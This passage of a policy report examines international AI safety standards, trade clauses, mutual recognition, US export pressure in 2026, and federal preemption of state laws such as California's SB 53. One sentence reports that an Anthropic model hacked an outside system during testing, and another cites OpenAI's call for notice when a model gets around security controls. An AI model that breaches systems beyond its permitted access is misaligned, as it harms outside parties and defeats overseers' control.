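Rethink Trade, a programme of the American Economic Liberties Project, an anti-monopoly group, calls such clauses "international preemption", after the term that normally describes a higher government's law displacing a lower government's. The group's *Economic Liberties Investigation Reveals Big Tech's Ploy* (2023) accuses technology companies of using trade deals to block laws on privacy, monopolies and algorithms that Congress and the White House were considering. *Tech Firms Seek to Hijack Biden's Indo-Pacific Economic Framework (IPEF) Negotiations*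 (2023) argues that the rules would also forbid governments from requiring a review of AI before it is released. *100+ U.S. State Bills Jeopardized by Big Tech-Supported "Digital Trade" Scheme* applies the argument to state bills.

Events in Brussels partly support this charge, since a trade commitment did limit what lawmakers proposed there. But "preemption" overstates the legal effect in the United States. When Congress approves a trade agreement, it normally provides that American laws prevail over any conflicting terms, and that only the federal government may ask a court to strike down a state law for breaching the agreement. A foreign government could still retaliate, and lawmakers might weaken a bill to avoid that. The more than 100 bills counted are also only possible conflicts, and a panel might find that an exception covers many of them.

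Less partisan researchers have similar worries. The Blavatnik School of Government's *AI governance and the future of digital trade policy* (2024) argues that regulators need source code for some conformity checks and audits, and proposes revising the clauses. Barfield's *No, Debates over Artificial Intelligence Regulation Do Not Preclude Digital Trade Rules* (2024) argues that unsettled AI policy is no reason to stop negotiating. He may be right if negotiators write an exception that clearly allows checks before release. The clause in the United States' agreement with Mexico and Canada doesn't clearly allow them.

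In October 2023 the Biden administration withdrew American support for source-code and data-flow rules in WTO talks on electronic commerce, to give Congress room to regulate. Tech Policy Press' *Trade Pacts Should Not Have Special Secrecy Guarantees for Source Code* praised the decision for dropping secrecy rights that the first Trump administration had proposed. The Hinrich Foundation's *Why does the US hate digital trade* objected that the decision ignored how domestic policy affects America's wider aims abroad, but accepted that AI had changed the debate over source code. The text negotiators settled on in July 2024 left source code out, though earlier agreements kept their source-code clauses.

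### American pressure in 2025 and 2026

The United States can threaten tariffs over a foreign rule even if the rule doesn't break a treaty. Under Section 301 of the Trade Act of 1974, the US Trade Representative can investigate a foreign practice, decide that it is unreasonable and burdens American commerce, and then impose tariffs without a ruling from a neutral panel.

The clearest American success came in June 2025, when Canada dropped its tax on digital services after President Trump broke off trade talks over it. That August he threatened further tariffs on countries with digital taxes or with special rules for online services and markets.

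Platform rules became the main target of US trade pressure in 2026. In July, members of Congress asked for a Section 301 investigation of two EU laws, the Digital Markets Act and the Digital Services Act (Stanciuc, 2026, *US lawmakers press Trump to open trade probe into EU tech rules*). Later that month, Trump announced an investigation of the EU and complained of unfair fines on American technology companies (CBS News, 2026, *Trump says U.S. will investigate EU trade practices*). South Korea's trade minister spent four days in Washington that week and told lawmakers and companies, including Google and Apple, that Korea's digital laws don't discriminate against Americans (Park, 2026, *Ahead of US Section 301 follow-up, Yeo Han-koo wages "trade diplomacy" in Washington*).

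*Comments of ITIF* (Balbontin and Nagrath, 2026), an American think tank's filing to the US Trade Representative, calls for a Section 301 investigation of the EU and lists complaints about streaming, copyright, delivery prices and fines. None of its headings concerns AI safety. The Trade Representative's Section 301 findings against 14 economies in November 2026 were about excess manufacturing capacity (USTR, 2026).

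Several bilateral deals require or promise acceptance of American standards, but mainly for cars and medical products. In 2025 Japan agreed to admit cars certified under American safety rules without further tests, and Indonesia agreed to accept American car standards and the US Food and Drug Administration's approvals of medical devices. The EU and the United States announced that they intended to recognise each other's car standards. If Japan made the same promise for AI, it would be setting aside its own rules without an equivalent American requirement to replace them, because no American federal law appears to require a safety certificate for a frontier model.

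Some American pressure has been directed at AI safety rules specifically. In April 2025, the American mission to the EU wrote to the European Commission to oppose its draft code of practice for general-purpose AI models, according to Bloomberg. The Commission published the code that July anyway. American lobbying may also have helped delay the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems.

A dispute over platform rules can also affect AI regulation. In January 2026 the European Commission opened an investigation under the Digital Services Act into the social network X over sexualised images made with its Grok chatbot. If the United States forced the EU to weaken that law, the EU would lose a way to police some AI products, even though the two sides had not negotiated about AI safety.

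## Who proposes shared AI standards, and what would the proposals leave governments free to do?

The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind made the most detailed proposals for shared AI safety standards in 2026, while governments signed several vaguer texts. None of these proposals or texts openly forbids a country from setting stricter rules, and most don't address the question. Governments face more immediate pressure over access to AI models and chips. Two of the executives would reserve advanced models or chips largely for countries that join their scheme, and in June 2026 the United States showed that foreigners can suddenly lose a model they rely on.

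### The June 2026 suspension

On 12 June 2026 Anthropic switched off its two most advanced models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for every user. President Trump, citing national security, had ordered the company to block foreign nationals from using them, according to Arab News' *G7 leaders discuss ‘trusted partners’ access to cutting-edge US AI models* (2026). Mythos is good at finding flaws in computer code, and security experts feared it would be used to attack banks. But before the order, Anthropic had also let selected organisations in more than 15 countries, including some power and water suppliers, use it defensively to scan their own systems.

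A Canadian water company that depended on Mythos would have lost access to it under the order, regardless of what Canada's own AI law required. Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* reports that the order was an export control and that Anthropic spent two and a half weeks negotiating the models' release with no established procedure.

Leaders of the G7, a group of seven wealthy democracies, were meeting in Évian, France, that week. Newsday reported that President Macron called it a "good thing" that American officials saw the danger of frontier models, but criticised the order as "strictly nationalist". Bloomberg Government's *Macron Seeks Way Around Trump’s Ban on Anthropic’s AI Models* (2026) describes his search for a way to supply the models through "trusted partners".

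One diplomat told Reuters that those partners could have been countries or companies. If Washington approved a French bank directly, the bank could use the model without the French government having any say in the terms. Reports of the talks mention no condition about a partner's own AI rules, so the scheme was a way around an export control, not yet a safety standard.

Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) reports that Anthropic was then working with the American government to offer Mythos to a broader group, including international partners. OpenAI, hoping to avoid a similar order, had agreed to launch GPT-5.6 only to government-vetted partners. It released the model publicly in July after tests with the Commerce Department.

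Brookings' *The Trump administration’s embargo on Anthropic’s latest models scorches its hopes* argues that the US government should have worked with its allies instead of surprising them, and should review leading models through the international network of safety institutes. Allies would have seen the evidence for a restriction before it took effect, but they would still have needed American consent to get the model.

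### Altman's forum

The chief executives of the leading AI companies joined the G7 leaders for lunch on 17 June, five days after Anthropic switched off its models. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, told reporters afterwards that companies and governments were converging on a US-led forum where democratic countries could work on AI safety standards. He called standards a pathway to "ongoing and continued access to the frontier models", according to Axios' *Trump and AI CEOs discuss global AI rules* (2026).

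OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, set out the idea in the *Financial Times* two weeks later. His forum would establish accepted standards, analyse the abilities and risks of models, and make the technology available to "nations and companies that participate and follow the rules", according to SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman calls for US-led international forum to set global AI standards* (2026). He pointed to aviation safety rules, international financial standards and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear programmes. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* describes access to frontier models and markets as the forum's leverage.

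Accounts of the article leave it unclear whether a member could set a stricter standard than the forum's. Suppose the forum sets safety level 5 and country A, from the earlier example, wants level 8. If following the rules means requiring at least level 5, A can keep level 8 and still get the models. If it means admitting every model the forum has cleared, A must accept level 5 or go without. Altman also wrote that people everywhere should "determine for themselves how best to use" AI. That favours national choice, but he was writing about how people use the technology, not what a developer must do before selling it.

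Conditional access could stop a race to the bottom. In the earlier game, a country with lax rules got 4 points if its partner was strict and 2 if its partner was lax. Suppose a lax country also loses access to models worth 2 points. Its payoffs fall to 2 and 0, while a strict country still gets 3 and 1, so strict rules are better whatever the partner does. But the same threat would deter stricter rules just as well if the forum treated its standard as a ceiling, because a country that required more safety than the standard would lose the 2 points.

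The threat of withholding American models also can't restrain the United States, since nobody else could cut off its access to them. If Washington relaxed its own rules, the forum would need some other way to respond. And a country that could get a comparable model elsewhere would lose less by staying out.

Checking compliance would also be hard. SiliconANGLE points out that inspectors can physically examine aircraft and nuclear plants, but developers train frontier models in data centres that outsiders can barely see into.

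It isn't clear which countries could join. In May, The Express Tribune (2026), citing Bloomberg, reported that OpenAI supported an American-led global body with China as a member, but in June Lehane spoke only of democratic countries.

### Hassabis's standards body

In *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposes starting with an American institution. His model is the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private body that polices American brokers under federal oversight. Industry would pay most of the costs, and the board would include independent technical experts and representatives of open-source developers.

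The body would set benchmarks, and models that scored above a threshold would count as frontier-class. At first, developers would voluntarily submit these models up to 30 days before release, for tests of cyber abilities, biological threats and signs of deception. Once the tests proved reliable, frontier-class models would have to pass them before going on sale in the United States, wherever their developers were based. Models below the threshold would be exempt. The body could also coordinate a slowdown among leading developers if the danger grew.

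If a French company built such a model, it would have to pass the American test to sell the model in the United States, but not to sell it in France. France could keep its own law and test American models again. Hassabis doesn't discuss stricter foreign rules or whether the American body would accept a French test. His proposal therefore contains no mutual recognition, although he hopes it will lead to shared international standards.

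Other governments might start to rely on the American tests anyway, much as companies sometimes apply EU rules outside Europe. Hassabis wants the body to update its evaluations perhaps every quarter, which is sensible given how quickly tests become too easy for the best models. But if French law accepted a pass on the American tests, the requirement in France could change four times a year without any French official approving the changes. France could instead accept one version at a time and review each update, though this would cause some delay.

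ITPro's *Google DeepMind boss Demis Hassabis issues call to action on AI safety* casts doubt on whether rivals such as China would heed an American body. A Chinese company that wanted American customers might have to heed it, but one that gave away its model's weights would have much less to lose by ignoring it. This is a serious gap, because Hassabis wants the rules to cover open models and told Axios that within 18 months dangerous cyber, biological and nuclear capabilities could exist in open-source models beyond any government's control.

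### From "mutual recognition" to "compatible standards"

Anthropic's *Third-party testing as a key ingredient of AI policy* (2024), an older proposal, mentions mutual recognition by name. It lists among the benefits of a good outside testing system that countries could coordinate by "developing shared standards and experimenting with Mutual Recognition agreements". Anthropic didn't specify what the agreements would recognise. Because the paper is about testing, the phrase fits accepting foreign test results or certificates better than accepting foreign rules. Country A could accept foreign results or certificates and keep its level 8.

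Anthropic imagined two stages of testing. A fast automated test would look broadly for danger and would be designed to raise false alarms rather than miss something. If it found a possible problem, experts would investigate more thoroughly. Foreign regulators could probably rely on the automated stage first, since they could rerun it, whereas the expert stage depends more on the testers' skill.

Tests that rely on classified information would be even harder for other countries to recognise. Anthropic expected governments themselves to test for a few national security dangers, and noted that some of the relevant knowledge is classified, so only certain governments can do this testing well. An ally without clearance would have to accept the results without seeing the test questions.

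Two years later Anthropic (2026) published a much more detailed framework, written mainly for the American federal government. It would require the largest developers to test for four dangers: biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control over AI, and automated research that speeds up the other three. It encourages other countries to "tailor" the recommendations to their "capacity and authority". The framework does not mention recognition between countries, and its passage on preemption concerns American states.

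Some of its provisions would still help a foreign government that wanted to rely on an American evaluation. Developers' public risk reports would have to give readers enough information to reach roughly the same conclusion as someone who had seen everything. Outside evaluators would be free to publish their disagreements. These rules address the problem METR faced when confidential evidence changed its view of why a risk was low.

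The framework also tries to stop developers from shopping for lenient evaluators. An agency could rate the evaluators and assign highly rated ones to developers at random. Recognition could undo this if countries accepted one another's evaluators, because a developer could go to whichever country had the most lenient ones, as medical device makers could among Europe's notified bodies. To prevent this, the countries would also have to share the rating and the random assignment.

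In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wants democracies to form a coalition and coordinate their policies on AI's risks, so that companies can comply with "compatible standards" and regulators can learn from one another. He never uses the term mutual recognition. He is more specific about medicines, for which he suggests harmonising countries' approval systems.

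Each nation would keep "full authority over its own affairs", which appears to let a member demand more than the others. Countries that are less naturally aligned could join if they were "prepared to meet the coalition's standards", which sounds like a minimum. But members would share chips and chipmaking equipment freely and deny them to adversaries, and the coalition would try to make life outside it "less and less attractive". A government would keep its legal freedom, but it would have to weigh any serious disagreement against losing its access to chips.

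On 9 September 2026, OpenAI asked Congress for mandatory national safety rules. *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules* (Shah, 2026) quotes the company as "increasingly convinced that compatible international standards will be necessary". OpenAI wants the standards to cover how to measure AI abilities, manage risk and preserve human control, and when to slow or stop development.

Neither Amodei nor OpenAI defines "compatible," which could mean two things. Two countries' standards might be compatible if one test provided the evidence for both, even if one country required a score of 8 and the other a score of 4. Or they might be compatible only if a developer that met one standard automatically met the other, in which case the first country could not require an 8 while the second required a 4.

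OpenAI's post on the Appia Foundation points towards the first meaning. It describes a network of national institutions that would establish shared methods and "recognize trusted evidence". Under that arrangement, country A could keep its 8.

OpenAI's proposals on incidents would restrict governments even less. The Next Web's *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns* lists clear reporting rules among the company's requests, along with prompt written notice when a model gets around security controls. Internationally, OpenAI wants trusted channels for sharing findings about risks, and coordinated responses. On the day OpenAI published its requests to Congress, Anthropic disclosed a fourth case in which one of its models had hacked an outside system during testing, and the next victim could easily be in another country. A government that hears about such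 an incident early can still decide whether to tighten its rules, so sharing reports doesn't limit its freedom.

### What governments have signed

The Trump administration has opposed international AI institutions but has considered American-led international standards. At the AI summit in New Delhi in February 2026, the White House technology adviser Michael Kratsios said "we totally reject global governance of AI", according to Common Dreams. At the G7 lunch in June, Trump and senior officials discussed an American-led effort to coordinate global standards. By September, Trump was calling for AI to be left "exactly where it is". Gold (2026) contrasts this position even with that of China's leader, Xi Jinping, in *White House is isolated in brushing off AI safety*.

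The *Joint Statement on AI Opportunity Partnership* of June 2026 is closer to the administration's deregulatory side. In the text published by Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, the signatories support "pro-innovation regulation", plan joint work on energy, minerals, chips and research, and intend to explore exporting their AI technology together. The statement sets no safety standard and does not explicitly limit national rules. A signatory could still pass a strict law, though its partners might object that the law was not "pro-growth".

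The G7 leaders were more willing to discuss harmonisation when it concerned child safety. Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* reports that their child safety commitments included moving from isolated national regulations towards a "harmonized, interoperable framework among advanced economies". The framework's terms would determine whether a country could adopt stricter protections for children.

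In September the United States hosted innovation ministers from the G20, a group of major economies. *The US will ask the G20 not to build anything* (Stan, 2026) reports that the United States would urge members not to create new institutions for governing AI, while Canada planned to argue for balancing innovation with public trust and safety. Stan calls the American request procedural because it concerned bodies that could write rules, not the content of the rules.

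The G20 ministers created no such body, but they did not rule out creating one. IANS's *G20 seals pact on new emerging technologies principles* (2026) reports that they reached consensus. In *The Carolina Principles for Emerging Technologies* (G20, 2026), the ministers call on members to "develop their own policies and preserve national sovereignty", while allowing for international discussions. This protects countries that want strict rules as much as those that want none, so the EU can keep its AI Act and the United States can decline to copy it.

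Other parts of the principles tend to discourage new regulation. Governments aim to write new rules only for problems that existing law can't adequately handle, and to consider what people lose when AI is adopted slowly. A frontier safety law could meet these conditions, since older product laws were hardly written for software that might help someone build a biological weapon. The G20 can't compel anyone, but Stan expects governments to cite its language at home.

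In a separate statement, the G20 ministers recognised that AI could help compare countries' standards and reduce "duplicative testing" in "various sectors". For example, a government might use AI to check whether two countries' car crash tests measure the same thing. That would make recognition easier in the car industry, but it would not resolve any questions about AI models.

The ministers affirmed that "consumers will determine which AI models best meet their needs". Competition can meet consumers' needs on price and quality, but it does less to protect a hospital that someone attacks with an AI model, because the hospital didn't choose that model.

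At the same meeting, China argued that the United Nations should be the main channel for AI standards. Yicai's *二十国集团创新部长会议在美国北卡罗来纳州举行* (2026), a Chinese news report, summarises the speech by the vice commerce minister, Jiang Chenghua. He cited Xi's call for countries to align their AI strategies, rules and technical standards, and he wanted a global standards system that is open, fair and non-discriminatory. The summary doesn't mention whether the standards would bind anyone or whether a country could exceed them. A UN process would give Kenya a formal voice that it wouldn't have in a coalition of rich democracies. But the United States and China would both have to accept the result, which could slow the process or weaken the standards.

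The Paris Declaration of 9 November 2026 goes further on safety than the G20 texts. Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom signed it, as did Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and Synthesia. The United States is not on the list of signatories, although two leading American developers are. China, Germany, Italy, Google and Meta are also absent, and the list includes no reasons for any of these absences.

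The declaration relies on standards that national authorities set or recognise, so France could adopt a foreign standard or write a stricter one. According to the text published by the Dutch Ministry of Foreign Affairs, the signatories also plan a public repository of test methods and results, though they promise to publish only "non-sensitive" findings.

Some of the companies' promises are loosely worded. They will support independent evaluation "as appropriate and consistent with existing practices", so a company that already allows little outside testing could argue that it needn't change. They commit more firmly to mechanisms that can stop a model they control, even during training or internal use. The signatories value sharing timely information about serious incidents, but will only explore whether a new cooperation mechanism would help.

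| Proposal | Who sets the standard | Does it bind? | Can a country go further? | What outsiders lose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2024 | Governments, industry and researchers | A few tests, through national law | Not addressed | Nothing stated |
| Anthropic, June 2026 | Each government | Yes, if enacted | Countries may tailor it | Nothing stated |
| Amodei's coalition | Member democracies | As a condition of joining | Apparently yes | Chips and chipmaking equipment, for adversaries |
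| Altman's forum | An American-led forum | As a condition of access | Unclear | Frontier models |
| Hassabis's body | An American body | Voluntary, later required for the US market | Not addressed | US sales of models that don't pass |
| OpenAI, September 2026 | Governments, with compatible approaches abroad | Yes in the US, unspecified abroad | Not addressed | Nothing stated |
| AI Opportunity Partnership | Nobody | No | Not addressed | A part in joint projects |
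| G20 texts | Each member | No | Yes | Nothing |
| Paris Declaration | National authorities, with common technical standards | Political promise only | Yes | Nothing stated |
| China at the G20 | Mainly the UN | Not stated | Not stated | Nothing stated |

### The companies' reasons

The executives give safety reasons for wanting common standards. Anthropic argued in 2024 that testing by individual companies isn't enough, because each company decides for itself whether its model is safe. It also feared that a serious accident would lead to hasty rules that were "stifling and ineffective". Hassabis writes that commercial and geopolitical competition is pushing development ahead of scientists' understanding. Altman presents his forum as protection against "the commercial pressures that can lead to unsafe racing".

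They also have commercial reasons, some of which they state openly. Amodei writes that international coordination would make safety policies "less burdensome to industry" as well as more effective.

American leadership would also suit companies whose closest relationships are with American regulators. Lehane's *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action* presents American state laws as groundwork for a "US-led global framework". But the companies have a reason to fear Washington acting alone. Hassabis called the June order "a bit of a wake-up call" that showed the need for something sturdier than improvised directives. A clear standard would give developers and their foreign customers some protection from sudden orders.

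Axios' *New global order* (2026) reports that Altman warned leaders at the G7, "Do not cede your responsibilities to AI labs like mine." Foreign leaders repeatedly told him that they wanted the AI companies as dependable partners. Those leaders may want both the companies' products and some independence from the companies, and a shared standard doesn't necessarily give them both.

### The critics' case

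Tom Wheeler, a former chairman of the US Federal Communications Commission, thinks the companies mainly want to avoid rules that differ between countries. In Brookings' *G7 should accept AI standards offer, but make it enforceable* (2026), he quotes Amodei's appeal to the leaders to "resist the temptation to splinter". Wheeler considers the concern legitimate, but warns that purely technical standards would solve the companies' problem while letting governments appear to act, creating "the appearance of accountability but without substance".

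A technical standard can describe how to measure a model's ability to help with cyberattacks without setting a level at which the developer must withhold the model. Two governments could follow the standard and still allow a dangerous model to be sold. The measurement is still useful, because a government can't enforce a limit that nobody knows how to measure.

Wheeler would accept the companies' offer if governments and civil society helped write the standards and the standards were enforceable. He argues that international rules on money laundering and bank capital are already enforceable in practice. He would also add standards for how AI companies treat competitors and customers, for example on access to computing power.

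Wheeler's first change addresses who decides, and his second makes the decision harder to ignore. Neither change settles whether a country may exceed the standard, and he doesn't discuss that question. It matters more once a standard is enforceable, because a voluntary ceiling couldn't stop country A from keeping its 8. His proposed competition rules might also help smaller firms a lot without changing how developers test for dangerous abilities.

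Other critics fear *regulatory capture*, in which an industry gains control over the rules meant to restrain it. Axios points out that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic already have the lawyers and technical staff to handle complicated certification, while start-ups and open-source developers don't. The proposals partly address this by exempting smaller developers. Anthropic's 2026 framework would spare start-ups the costs of certification until they became serious competitors. It would cover only companies that train models with more than 10²⁵ computing operations and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion on research and development.

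Anthropic warned in 2024 that industry-led consortia might favour approaches with high compliance costs, which larger companies can more easily afford. Industry would provide most of the money for Hassabis's body, although he told Axios that a majority of its board would be independent. Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark called the plan "excellent". Independent directors may be enough to prevent industry capture in the United States, where Congress could also step in. A foreign government that adopted the body's standard would also adopt any industry bias in it, and would have fewer ways to correct that bias.

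The Toda Peace Institute's *The limits of a coalition of democracies* raises a different objection to Amodei's coalition. It argues that managing a global risk requires *verification*, meaning the ability to check what developers are doing, and legitimacy among the people who have to obey the rules. A coalition of friendly democracies would struggle with both, because some of the risks lie outside it and outsiders would have had no part in writing its standards. The institute points to the treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons and the IAEA's inspections, which governments designed for rivals as well as friends.

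Amodei answers that the coalition should grow and ideally include everyone. Starting small may be faster, and a group that includes the United States could oversee many of the leading developers. But it couldn't inspect Chinese developers, and denying China chips might make its government less willing to let inspectors in later.

### Opposition to regulation and support for a common rule

A company that wants one international rule and an opponent of all regulation may both object when a country adopts something stricter, so their positions can look alike. Suppose the shared standard has a strictness of 5 and France proposes 8. The opponent of regulation would have objected to the 5 as well, while the company may accept 5, or even 8, as long as every country adopts it.

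The companies' 2026 proposals support some regulation. Amodei wants the government to be able to block a dangerous model. OpenAI asked Congress for compulsory safety evaluations before release, and supports standards on when to stop development "even if that means slowing the advancement of model capabilities". Before the G20 meeting, by contrast, the White House argued against creating any new institutions. But the same administration ordered the strictest control on frontier models that summer, so it can't be opposed to every restriction.

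Companies could sincerely support a strong common rule and still resist a country that went beyond it. Or they could accept stricter national rules as long as the tests were the same everywhere, because shared tests alone would save them much of the repeated work. Their published proposals are consistent with either position.

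## Have recognition clauses been used to hold off American state AI laws?

Companies have tried to use recognition clauses to hold off state AI safety laws, but no clause appears to have displaced one so far. In August 2025 OpenAI asked California to treat a developer as compliant with state law if it had signed the EU's code of practice or a safety agreement with a federal agency. California enacted a much narrower clause, which accepts only federal incident-reporting rules that are about as strict as the state's own. State laws now face a greater threat from preemption by Congress, which would replace them with federal rules. OpenAI and Anthropic both support some preemption, but both also want binding federal rules, and OpenAI has backed several state bills.

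### OpenAI's letter to California

In the summer of 2025, California's legislature was considering SB 53, a bill on frontier models that an Assembly committee's analysis describes as light-touch. The largest developers would have to publish a safety protocol, follow it, publish a report on each model they released, and tell the state about critical incidents. The bill set no standard for the protocols beyond requiring developers to explain whether and how they managed risks of more than 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage.

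*Recognition of International and Federal AI Safety Frameworks for State Law Compliance* (Lehane, 2025), a letter OpenAI sent to Governor Gavin Newsom on 11 August, recommended that California consider developers compliant "when they sign onto a parallel regulatory framework" such as the EU code, or when they enter a safety agreement with a federal agency. OpenAI was well placed to benefit, because it had announced the week before that it would sign the code and had already agreed to let CAISI, the American AI safety institute, evaluate its models for abilities that matter to national security.

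Lehane argued that the code already contained requirements similar to many that California was considering, and that federal experts could run tests no state could, because some require classified information. The next day, OpenAI (2025) warned of a "patchwork" of rules from about 1,000 AI bills in state legislatures. That number exaggerates the problem for a frontier developer, since most such bills never pass and few concern catastrophic risks.

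The table compares the two substitutes with the law California eventually passed.

| | SB 53 as enacted | EU code of practice | CAISI agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | Published, with justified redactions | Sent to the EU's AI Office, with a public summary where necessary | None known |
| Report on each new model | Published | Sent to the AI Office | None known |
| Serious incidents | Reported within 15 days, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger | Reported within 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | None known |
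| Outside testing | Developer must disclose how far it used outsiders | Usually required for the riskiest models | Government tests, by agreement |
| Penalties | Up to $1 million per violation | European fines from August 2026 | None |

Lehane was right that the EU code has many of the same requirements, and some of them are stricter. Under OpenAI's proposal, Californians would mainly have lost the right to read the safety frameworks and reports, and their attorney general would have lost the power to act on them. Californians would have lost more if a developer had chosen the federal agreement, because OpenAI proposed that either the code or the agreement should be enough. CAISI might have found dangers that a public report would miss, but it couldn't have fined a developer that stopped cooperating.

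A signature would have been worth even less in the first year, because the European Commission couldn't fine developers of general-purpose models until August 2026. Until then, a developer that signed the code and ignored it would have faced no fine from Brussels or California. European law wouldn't have applied at all to a model that the developer never offered in Europe, yet the signature would still have counted in California.

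As written, OpenAI's proposal would have had California accept a developer's commitment without checking whether the developer had met it. The proposal came in a letter, not a draft law, and lawmakers could have added conditions. OpenAI may also have assumed that developers would keep the promises they signed.

### The clause California enacted

SB 53 became law on 29 September 2025. The office of Senator Wiener, the bill's sponsor, describes it as turning companies' voluntary safety commitments into enforceable duties. The proposal in OpenAI's letter would have done nearly the opposite by letting a voluntary commitment substitute for a legal duty.

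Under the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a large developer's published framework must describe how it incorporates national and international standards. A developer can therefore build its framework on the EU code, but it still has to publish the framework and follow it. The law also lets developers include the required information on a new model in a longer document, such as the system card that many already publish, so they can avoid writing a second report while the information stays public.

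The clause closest to OpenAI's request covers incident reports. California's Office of Emergency Services may designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document if its reporting requirements are "substantially equivalent to, or stricter than" the state's. The federal document must also be intended to assess, detect or mitigate catastrophic risk. The statute requires both conditions, although a summary by the law firm Morrison Foerster (2025) presents them as alternatives. If either condition were enough, a weak federal guideline could qualify on its purpose alone.

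A developer that wants to use a designated federal rule must declare this to California. The state then deems the developer compliant only to the extent that it follows the federal rule, and treats any failure to follow that rule as a violation of state law. If the federal rule no longer meets the conditions, the state must revoke the designation.

Suppose a federal agency requires incident reports within 10 days. California could designate that rule because its own usual deadline is 15 days, and a developer that opted in would file one report instead of two. If that developer filed on day 12, it would break California law, even though it would have met the state's own deadline. If the agency later extended its deadline to 30 days, California would have to withdraw the designation. Under OpenAI's proposal, a developer that had signed the EU code would have counted as compliant in California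 regardless of when or whether it reported the incident.

California's clause has drawbacks too. The federal rule doesn't have to make developers send reports to California, so the state may hear about an accident late or not at all. Officials also have to judge what "substantially equivalent" means. The clause excludes foreign rules, however strict, so a developer can't satisfy it by meeting the EU code's deadlines, which are often shorter. Congress hasn't passed a reporting law for frontier AI that California could designate, so the clause is probably still untested.

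SB 53 also doesn't apply where it "strictly conflicts" with a contract between a developer and a federal body. A testing agreement that forbade publication of certain results might create such a conflict, if it was a binding contract. The law itself preempts any city or county rule adopted since the start of 2025 on how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk.

### New York, Illinois and "reverse federalism"

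New York and Illinois followed California. In July 2026, Lehane credited California with the basic disclosure rules, New York with showing that another state could adopt them, and Illinois with requiring independent checks of key disclosures. New York's RAISE Act also requires developers to report safety incidents within 72 hours. So far these states have mostly added to one another's protections, with little sign of a race to the bottom.

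This also makes complying with the patchwork of state laws cheaper than it might sound. A developer that reports every incident within 72 hours and hires an independent auditor already does much of what all three states require. Costs would rise faster if states set incompatible requirements, such as different tests for the same danger.

OpenAI set out its plan for these laws, which it calls *reverse federalism*, in a June 2026 blueprint for Congress. States would first pass matching laws, and Congress would then turn them into a national standard that displaces the state laws. OpenAI (2026) supports preempting state laws on "the same frontier safety risks" once a comprehensive federal framework is in place. SB 53, the RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 would all be candidates for preemption. States would keep their authority over matters such as the protection of young people, electricity and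 AI education.

In return, developers would have federal duties to evaluate severe risks, publish frameworks and reports, hire auditors every year, report incidents, secure their models' weights and protect whistleblowers. CAISI would evaluate the most capable models before release. It could recommend changes but couldn't block a model, and if it missed its deadline, the developer could release the model anyway. SB 53 doesn't let California block a release either, so the blueprint would add a compulsory test without removing any existing state power to block releases.

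The main criticism is that the blueprint settles preemption before the methods for measuring AI systems have been worked out. In *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, written for the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, Khan (2026) reviewed the blueprint provision by provision and found that it specified preemption "far more fully" than the measurement methods, definitions and assessors on which the other duties depend. For example, there is no accepted way to measure loss of control or how far AI is speeding up its own development. CAISI would have to develop the methods with the companies it was measuring.

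If Congress displaced the state laws at once but CAISI needed three years to develop its tests, California could not enforce SB 53 for those three years, and there would be no federal tests in the meantime. Such delays are common. Khan points out that Congress passed a law on reporting cyber incidents in 2022, and four years later the government still hadn't settled which incidents companies must report.

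The blueprint's preemption passage is short, and Khan criticises it for not defining "the same frontier safety risks", which could lead to years of lawsuits. Her comparison is about how soon each part could take effect. Congress can displace a law with one sentence, but a reliable test takes longer to create. She also acknowledges that Congress could quickly copy the disclosure and whistleblower rules from existing laws, so the gap needn't affect every duty. OpenAI's condition that the federal framework be "in place" would help if it meant a working system, but Congress could read it as requiring only that a law be passed.

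Mowshowitz, a writer who follows AI policy closely, was more favourable in *OpenAI Offers A New Policy Blueprint*. He thought something like this exchange could be acceptable if Congress got the details right. But he considered million-dollar fines far too small for these companies, and feared that federal officials might not enforce the rules once states no longer could. He would override only state provisions that a federal law duplicates, such as audit rules. If Congress overrode every state law on frontier risk and never returned to the subject, the first compromise would become permanent.

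### Preemption bills in Congress

The first large attempt to preempt state AI laws, the ten-year ban in the House's 2025 budget bill, offered nothing to replace them and later failed. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *AI Law Preemption Report* (2025) warned that the ban's broad wording could override many kinds of state law and leave a "regulatory vacuum". The Senate Commerce Committee's version worked by attaching conditions to federal funding.

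Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* reports that the administration's preemption proposals were dropped from two bills in 2025, and that attorneys general from 22 states and the District of Columbia, two of them Republicans, objected when the Federal Communications Commission tried to preempt state AI laws.

In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, offered a fuller exchange of federal rules for state ones in a draft called the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. It would displace state laws on AI development for three years (Roll Call, 2026). Frontier developers would have to disclose information about their models, obtain a form of outside audit and refrain from punishing whistleblowers, according to DLA Piper's *US Federal*. CAISI would get $100 million a year and what LawAI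 calls a "quasi-regulatory role" overseeing the organisations that verify developers' work.

The three-year limit would let states act again if they found the federal rules inadequate, although developers could release several generations of frontier models in that time. The House Democratic Commission on AI opposed the draft within hours. In July, Obernolte and Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act, a bill based on the draft.

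### The bill Anthropic circulated

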